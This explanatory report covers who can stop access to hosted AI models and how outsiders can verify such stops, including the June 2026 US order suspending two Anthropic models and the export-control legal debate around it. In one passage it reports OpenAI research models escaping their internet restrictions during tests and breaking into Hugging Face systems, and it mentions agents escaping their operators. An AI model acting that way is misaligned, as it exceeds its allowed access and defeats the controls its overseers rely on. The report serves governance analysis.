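# Who can stop access to an AI model, and how outsiders can check: authority and verification across borders

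## What it means to stop access to an AI model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that computers use to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users of the strongest systems, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, have neither. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on machines controlled by the company that developed it (the provider) or by a company that runs it in its own data centres or resells access to it (a cloud host, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft). The company that controls the machines can stop answering a user's requests, even if the user is in Nairobi and the machines are in Virginia.

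A stop order is an instruction to suspend, restrict or end access to a model, whoever issues it. The more common phrase in public debate is "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the idea with industrial safety, where shutdown systems halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. The comparison is limited because a refinery stands in one place and usually has one operator, whereas a request to an AI model passes through several companies, sometimes in several countries, each with its own means of stopping access.

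### How a request reaches the model

A person types a question into an application, or a program sends one automatically. The application attaches a credential, usually a secret key that identifies the paying account, and sends the request to an interface run by the provider or a cloud host. Software there checks the key, whether the account may use this model in this region, and whether it has used up its quota. If the request passes, it goes to a server whose chips hold the model's weights. The chips compute the answer, and the server sends it back by the same route.

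Ji and colleagues call the places where someone can interrupt this chain "intervention levels", which they say match the real layers of the technology only roughly. They call the parties able to interrupt it "intervention owners". An owner need not have developed the model or own it. The table combines their examples with controls that Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found in the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

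| Where the cut falls | Who can make it | A narrow cut | A broad cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The customer that runs it | Revoke one program's permissions | Close the application |
| Network | Network operators, or the customer's own IT staff | Block one internet address | Break the connections between many addresses |
| Cloud host's front door | The cloud host | Remove one customer's permission to use one model | Take the model off the platform |
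| Provider's front door | The provider | Lower one customer's quota or suspend the account | Withdraw the model from all customers |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

Most of these switches already exist for commercial reasons. Companies use quotas for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out scarce capacity. Ansari rates fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing a model in use as based on technology that at least one large vendor runs in production. This rating means only that the technology exists, not that it would withstand someone determined to get around it. Stopping access at one level can also leave other levels open. If a provider suspends a customer, that customer may still be able to buy the same model from a cloud host unless the host acts too.

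### Kinds of stop

"Switching off the AI" can mean several different actions. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes a range of responses for providers that find a problem after release. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists these as limits on particular users, how often they may call the model, capabilities or features, and permitted uses, as well as full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have less drastic options than shutdown so that they would act early. Their scheme covers customers who use a model through its provider's interface. When a stop crosses borders, the customers' nationality, the location of the machines and who holds copies of the weights also matter.

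The mildest way to stop access is to restrict a single account. Anthropic's usage policy, as Ansari describes it, lets the company throttle, suspend or terminate a customer. Even throttling can be severe. Anthropic's published limits range from 50 requests a minute for its first tier of customers to 4,000 for its fourth. A bank that has built its systems around the higher limit would still have access at the lower one, but probably not a working service.

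Blocking a country is coarser, and people easily confuse it with restricting where the model runs. Several vendors let customers choose the processing region; Anthropic's setting has the values "us" and "global". But a stop order usually concerns where the user is. A request from Paris can run on a chip in Ohio, so a rule about the chip's location doesn't block the user in Paris. To block that user, a provider needs a rule about where its customers are, such as OpenAI's list of supported countries.

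Nationality is even harder to check, because it stays the same when people cross borders and an ordinary request doesn't reveal it. When a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Anthropic withdrew both from everyone to be sure of complying, according to Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026).

A provider that withdraws a model from everyone doesn't have to decide which users to cut off. Providers do this routinely when they retire old versions. OpenAI announces a retirement by email and on a public page, then allows a transition period, which an emergency order would presumably cut short. But withdrawal ends only customers' access. The provider's own staff can still run the model for research or testing, and sometimes the danger comes from that use. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's research models got past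 the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that these models ran with reduced safeguards and that, by OpenAI's account, the incident did not affect the operation of its products. Closing every customer account would not have stopped those tests.

To stop a model that is already running, someone has to halt the computation itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches, limits on the links between chips, and hardware tracking among the controls that a data centre could apply. Tracking matters because nobody can switch off a machine without knowing where it is. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a newspaper article of September 2026, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that shutting down a single building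 "could be trivially easy" by cutting the power or the internet connection. However, this would also stop everything else running in the building.

All of this assumes that the machines belong to someone who will act. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no one can roll back all existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delist a model, which is a significant obstacle for casual wrongdoers, according to the report, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Developers can hide watermarks or fingerprints in a model to help trace its descendants, but this doesn't retrieve the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a downloaded model as "impossible to retract".

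Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs a model on its own infrastructure, and seventeen as plainly inadequate, because nearly all of them are implemented on a commercial platform that such a state doesn't use. Building the restriction into the model also helps little, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain them until the restriction disappears.

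The size of this gap is debatable. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary for British businesses, argues that third-party data centres host nearly all current AI systems, so disconnecting users from those data centres, or shutting them down, would work. That fairly describes what most firms buy. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that the best models with public weights have become closer in capability to the best closed models, so some of the models that no stop order can reach are capable ones.

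### Agents that keep running

Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user's next message, an agent keeps working on its own. It consists of a model and a harness, which is software that gives the model memory and tools and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. The harness and the model often run on different machines, so cutting off users does not by itself stop an agent.

Suspending a person's chat account does not stop an agent they already have running on a rented server with a separate key. If the provider finds and cancels that key, the harness loses access to the model but can call another one. Thinh Nguyen, a University of Florida law professor interviewed in the article on the internet shutdown, describes switching from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to a model in a private cloud, then to a Chinese one. A harness may need only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit on several computers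 at once. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

That seems too strong as a practical rule. A harness does nothing without a model to call, and a weaker substitute may be unable to finish what a stronger model began. If an agent is dangerous because of one exceptional model, cutting off that model may well be enough. But Nguyen is right that the provider has stopped only the model's part in the agent, and that the rest of the agent is on someone else's machine. If that machine also holds a copy of the weights, the provider can't stop the model either.

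An agent may also have sent out work before it is stopped. Gulf News describes an agent that passes a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody has to find out whether it is pending or complete.

Interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dated 20 August 2026 and quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Besides ending the agent's own process, the operator may also have to restrict its network access and break its connection to the model. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that customers give each agent its own identity on the cloud platform, so that they can revoke its access there if necessary. This works for agents that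 somebody has registered. For an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge, Ji and colleagues expect that several broader cuts to access may be necessary, with more coordination among those able to make them.

### The right to stop and the ability to stop

Legal authority is the right, under law or contract, to issue a stop order that the recipient must obey. Technical control is the practical ability to cut access, with or without the right to do so. CSET's intervention owners have technical control by definition, but someone else may or may not have the legal authority to order them to use it. With hosted models, the party with legal authority and the party with technical control can be in different countries.

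In September 2026 the British government rejected calls from members of Parliament for a statutory emergency trigger. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC it "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model or closing infrastructure would not prevent others from hosting the same model elsewhere. If Parliament had created the trigger anyway, a minister in London would have had legal authority over access in Britain to an American model, but the people able to disable that model at its source would have been employees of a provider and a data-centre operator in the United States. The minister would therefore have had to rely on others to stop access. The provider might have complied to protect its British business, or the minister could have ordered British network operators to block the service, which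 would not have disabled the model and which some users would have got round.

An employee with the right password, or a thief who has stolen it, can cut off a foreign country's users without the authority to do so.

### Four questions about any stop

Imagine a provider that receives a stop order late on a Friday, and a hospital abroad that loses its model an hour later. Both need to know the same four things:

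1. Was the issuer entitled to order this?
2. Is the order genuine?
3. Whom does it cover?
4. Did the recipient carry it out?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A letter may cite a real legal power but be forged, or come from a real official but exceed the office's powers. A provider that trusts too easily risks a false stop, which takes effect although no authorised body validly ordered it. A provider that insists on too much proof risks a missed stop, in which a validly decided order fails to take effect. The order's scope can also be too broad, cutting off people nobody meant to exclude, or too narrow, leaving the intended targets connected. On the last question, the hospital sees only that its requests fail, and the error message looks the same whether the chips are idle or serving someone else.

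Ji and colleagues say that officials considering an order should ask where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure to halt it would be, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. Good answers would make the order better targeted, but would not make it lawful or show the recipient that it came from the person whose name is on it.

A stop that passes all four tests can still be unwise. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that customers come to depend on a newly released model, which makes removing it disruptive, and that dependence has hardly lessened since. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt business workflows overnight and do economic harm if officials trigger it too readily or without clear standards. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's,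 worries that a shutdown could take away AI systems that find and repair insecure code, and push customers towards foreign competitors.

Failing to use the switch can also be a mistake. Vermeer observes that a company that shuts down a data centre exposes itself to liability and angry customers. He thinks a company is very unlikely ever to use the switch if it isn't liable for the harm that follows from doing nothing.

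## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and threatened it with criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, and most users did not regain access until 1 July. Few shutdowns have left so many documents, but nearly all of them reached the public through Anthropic or through journalists who had seen a copy. Outsiders could therefore check some of the steps but had to take others on trust.

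### Launch and warning, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

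Anyone with an account could check the launch by sending Fable 5 a request. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced on its blog that it offered the model from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm (Channy, 2026). *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, lists the model as active in both places on 10 June.

It is harder to establish whether the government had agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. In a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Not objecting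 is weaker than approving, and both accounts come from people close to Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), based on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved, traces the events to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and had told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

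### The order and the shutdown, 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not take them down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

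Later accounts blur this sequence. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. But according to Axios, whose account matches Herrera and Nolan's, the 90 minutes began with the phone call and ended nearly three hours before the letter arrived. So the deadline applied to an informal demand, and the formal order followed when Anthropic did not meet it.

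The letter imposed a licence requirement for foreign users but did not order Anthropic to switch the models off. Anthropic chose to shut them down worldwide because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

That night, outsiders could see that requests failed and could read Anthropic's explanation. AWS's message to its customers was a second piece of evidence. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on a site that collects outage notices, preserves the message: "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access" to both models, for all users in all regions. The copy is marked 01:26 on 13 June, with no time zone. If that is UTC, it was 9:26 pm on 12 June in Washington, which would fit both the 10 pm cut-off and the 12 June date on Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

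The AWS notice is useful because it comes from a second company with its own machines, and because it shows the route the order took. Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and Anthropic, not the government, asked the cloud host to act. But AWS reported only the request. It did not tell customers that it had finished revoking access, and its notice could not show what other cloud hosts had done. (IsDown, incidentally, filed the worldwide withdrawal as a "minor" outage in Northern Virginia.)

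A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Axios had attributed it to the White House. At this point the public knew that an order existed but had only the recipient's summary of its contents.

### The text of the letter, 15 to 18 June

Reuters saw a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on Monday 15 June. Bloomberg reported on its own copy the next day, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The Bloomberg report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter as requiring a licence for the export or transfer of either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located".

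The quoted wording is wider than Anthropic's summary, which mentioned only foreign nationals. Under that wording, an American using Fable 5 in Paris would also have needed a licence, because Paris is a destination outside the United States. The difference had no practical effect while the models were off for everyone, but it would have mattered if Anthropic had tried to reopen them to US citizens alone.

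The two news agencies described the letter's reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both are probably describing the same passage. The letter may have named the kind of risk that the law requires without giving facts to show that the risk existed, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that it contained no specific details of the concern.

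Outsiders could not settle the point by reading it for themselves. Bullock (2026), in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, wrote on 16 June that he had read the letter but that the PDF was not yet public. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

Four members of the House of Representatives also knew about the order indirectly. On 18 June, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wrote that their understanding came from "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts". Their first question asks Lutnick to confirm that the order was an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item. They even place the regulation in Title 14 of the federal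 code in one paragraph and in Title 15 in another.

The members also asked what evidence the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who in the administration would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June. The department's legal power to issue such a letter was disputed from the start.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

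David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks thought the problem was serious but easy to resolve. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and claimed that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

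Anthropic replied in its 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said it had watched a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. In a more detailed post on 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

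Both sides accept that the bypass existed, and that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before the letter and it did not. They dispute how much the bypass mattered, and were partly assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had actually produced. If weaker models can produce the same thing, the jailbreak did little new harm. An administration official told Axios that other models do not surpass the bar that Mythos set. On that view, the concern was the stronger capability behind the safeguards, which a later and better jailbreak might reach.

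Anthropic's tests can't rule that out. The company wrote on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, but that people would probably find such jailbreaks eventually. It argued that layered defences and close monitoring would keep the risk comparable to that of models already on the market.

Hardly any outsiders could judge between them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs the company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, but Anthropic had shared the report with her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Dawn, but their signatures don't show whether they had seen Amazon's findings.

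The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, describe an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. On this account, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. This dispute explains the letter's concern with foreign military intelligence at least as well as the jailbreak does.

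In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had assessed this jailbreak before 12 June, and what it had found if so. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

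### The return that did not happen

Around 18 June, a report spread that Fable 5 was back. TechJack Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* (2026), citing Anthropic, reported that the company had restored both models after six days, with mandatory identity checks and nationality-based blocks. Its headline presented the return as fact, but it noted under its sources that the link to Anthropic's announcement was broken and that no independent source had confirmed the return on the cloud platforms.

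Four days later the same site, TechJack Solutions, withdrew the story in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026). Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. On 24 June, Shah's *Claude Fable 5 Restored* (2026) still repeated the claim, citing TechJack. It also said that the system validated each user's passport status cryptographically and that its safety check delayed some requests by 150 milliseconds. Corsummit (2026) also gave 18 June as the date and described the nationality controls as conditions of the return.

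The reports of nationality checks seem to come from a real update to Anthropic's privacy policy, which said that some users would have to verify their age or identity with a government document. BitsMinds (2026) interpreted this as a way for US citizens to regain access to the models. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that the company updated the policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and had been planning age checks since December. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the change was unrelated to the two models. The checks would have been a poor way to confirm citizenship anyway, since most American driving licences don't show it.

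Several dated documents rule out a return on 18 June. The House members' letter of that day refers to the model's "continued unavailability", and Herrera and Nolan, writing that evening, reported that both models were still offline. Commerce's next letter, of 26 June, left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, and Anthropic's post gives 1 July as the date of return. In that post, Anthropic credits a new safety filter and doesn't mention nationality checks. The identity policy was due to take effect only on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 had come back for users worldwide, so they can't have regained access through it. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, was about right in expecting a return in early July, but it had also expected identity checks to make the return possible.

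The false story would have been hard to disprove by trying the models. A German user in Berlin who tried Fable 5 on 19 June would have got an error whether the models were still off or Anthropic had restored them behind a nationality check. Even an American's failed request might only have meant that the supposed identity check was incomplete. The story was also plausible that week, because Politico reported on 18 June that a deal was in progress, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul told reporters that he expected the models back "in the coming days". The quickest reliable check was Anthropic's status page, so outsiders were relying on the company to report its own compliance.

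### Mythos 5 returns to a list, 26 June

The first relaxation covered Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported it on the evening of 26 June. Lutnick had written to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the entities named in "Annex A" and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the original order. Read literally, the two letters allowed a foreign engineer at Anthropic to use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but not Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

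Several newsrooms obtained this letter and their quotations agree, so its wording is about as certain as an unpublished document's can be. The contents of the list are less certain. Semafor reported that it included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, but named none. DW described the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. A company that still couldn't reach Mythos 5 on 27 June would have had to ask Anthropic or the Commerce Department whether it was on the list.

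Permission also came before access was restored. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) begins by describing the models as back online on a limited basis, but further down a company spokesperson says that Anthropic is still working to restore access for the approved organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models might reach the wrong users. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns behind the order.

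### Who judged that the conditions were met?

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* recounts that Reuters first reported the news from an unnamed source and Anthropic confirmed it within hours. Lutnick then confirmed it on X, which put both parties on the record.

The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that it stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Customers can at least see when a request is blocked, because Fable 5 notifies them and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

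The rest were promises. According to The Next Web, Lutnick's letter records that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's post lists four commitments that partly overlap with these, and presents them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, not as conditions for restoring access to the models. The table lists what the post offered and what evidence outsiders had.

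| What Anthropic reported or promised | Who could judge it | What an outsider had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique | Anthropic and CAISI | A figure of over 99%, without the number of attempts |
| Government testers get early access to important new models and their safeguards | The government testers | Nothing before the next such release |
| Officials hear quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse | The officials who receive the reports | Threat reports that Anthropic publishes later |
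| Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research | The government partners | No amounts |
| Companies and government agree a shared security standard | The participants | Four draft criteria for scoring how severe a jailbreak is |

Only the classifier could have been tested by 30 June. The other items concern future conduct, so the government could have found only that Anthropic had agreed to them, not that it had fulfilled them.

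The testing took place inside Commerce, the department that had issued the order. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce's CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls. Lutnick made the decision, and in a post on X quoted in GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This answers in practice the House members' question about who decides, but their question about criteria is harder to answer from what the government and Anthropic released.

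Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion makes the criteria harder to understand. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that "they are extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards, their general weakness can't have been the reason for keeping Fable 5 offline. The single reported bypass may have been the whole objection. Or the government may have changed its standard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts from mid-June in which officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and two weeks later officials accepted one that stops a known technique in over 99% of cases. It is also possible that the commitments mattered more than the filter. Choosing between these explanations would require CAISI's findings in its own words.

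### Fable 5 comes back, 1 July

Outsiders could test directly whether access had returned. Classmethod did so at 15:50 Japanese time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington). AWS now listed Fable 5 as active in five regions, which did not include Stockholm, one of the original two. Classmethod sent a request by a route that uses only American data centres and got an answer in about two and a half seconds.

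Other routes failed. A worldwide route returned an internal error three times from Virginia and a different error, about data-retention settings, from Tokyo. A third interface returned a message in every region that the model "does not exist". Someone who had tried only that interface would have concluded that the suspension was still in force. On the route that worked, Classmethod had asked the model to confirm its name, and it answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, without specifying which Claude model. The evidence that Fable 5 had answered was the label on the route, which AWS controls.

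Some reports misstated the terms of the return. According to Anthropic's post, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and would need usage credits after that. The Next Web instead reported that Anthropic was capping usage at half the normal weekly limits until 7 July, before a return to full availability.

The end of the order did not fully restore access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes both models as available again to their respective users, and a banner on Anthropic's post says access to both is "now restored". But in the post itself, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is back for a set of US organisations and that the company is still coordinating with the government to widen access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. By then Commerce no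 longer required a licence for any of them. A foreign partner still waiting for Mythos 5 in early July could not tell from these documents whether Anthropic was holding it back by choice or because officials had asked it to.

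## Whether export control law gives the power to stop access

Export control law mostly concerns things that pass from one party to another, such as a chip, a program or a technical drawing. Fable 5's foreign users received only answers to their requests, while the model's weights stayed on the servers. The Commerce Department still based its June order on export control law. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allowed this, and the order ended before any court ruled.

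### How an is-informed letter works

Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the permanent statutory authority for the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which exports need a licence. Some licence requirements depend on the item and its destination, while others, in Part 744, depend on who will use the item and for what. Section 744.22, for example, concerns military intelligence. Its second paragraph lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) add a licence requirement by amending the regulations, publishing a separate notice or informing a person individually. An is-informed letter uses the last option.

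The requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the letter lets BIS act without first proposing a rule and inviting public comment. The company may still export if it gets a licence, but each export before then is a violation. According to News Times, Lutnick's letter described how Anthropic could apply for a licence.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, according to S&P Global. But Commerce can impose a licence requirement without their formal sign-off by sending a company an is-informed letter, BIS head Kessler told Congress.

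Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes them as private notices about specific customers, often followed by public restrictions. A chipmaker that receives one knows which customer it can no longer supply. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign person in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

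Just Security and Rozenshtein both wrote before Bloomberg made the letter's contents public on 16 June, so they had to infer its legal basis and rely on Anthropic's summary of its scope. Both named the right statute, but Just Security described the is-informed power as covering exports linked to weapons of mass destruction, whereas Lutnick had cited the military-intelligence rule and a provision on emerging technologies, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). Rozenshtein couldn't tell whether Commerce meant to control the weights, the dangerous answers or all access to the running model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and the law firm Mayer Brown's client note, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), came later and could work from the letter itself.

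To justify the whole order, Commerce would have to show that the models are controlled technology, that using one remotely is an export, and that the cited provisions apply to all foreign nationals.

### The model as controlled technology

The government can fairly argue that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as physical goods. Loveless, an export attorney, makes this point in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and adds that a frontier model, which has both civilian and military uses, is exactly the kind of capability the controls exist to govern.

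The weights fit this description best, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". A control on the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, but not ordinary users, who never receive them. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If Anthropic gives the weights to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco who has a work visa but not permanent residence, it has legally exported them to Brazil. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

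Lutnick's letter covered more than model weights. Mayer Brown says that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a machine. The letter did not identify the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, long before systems like Claude existed.

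Rozenshtein suggests avoiding this problem by treating the model's answers as the technology. If Fable 5 writes working attack code, that code may be information necessary to use software that the regulations already cover. This would also make the next premise easier to establish, since the answer clearly reaches the user. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the two models but mentioned neither their answers nor any controlled item that those answers would help to make. Most answers, such as a summary of a contract, would not qualify anyway because they are no use for attacking a network. A ban on every answer makes sense only as a precaution in case the filters fail to stop the dangerous ones, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters were good enough.

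The Commerce Department could have avoided some of this by putting advanced models on its public control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. The Harvard essay calls this exception a "plausible out", but it is hard to reconcile with the company's other arguments. Using the model may not be an export if customers never receive it, but in that case Anthropic has hardly disseminated it either. The argument for the exception is even weaker for Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

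### Remote use as an export

BIS's own guidance is the main obstacle to using export control law to stop access. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the firm wrote on 30 June.

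Giving someone inside the United States access to a model can be a deemed export only if it involves a "release". According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees the text of an answer but not the model's weights, source code or design, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as a release of the model.

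Commerce would probably reply by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce part of the model, selling answers passes on some of the technology. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this danger, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way.

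The Harvard essay answers this by comparing a model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, though the work is laborious. The regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

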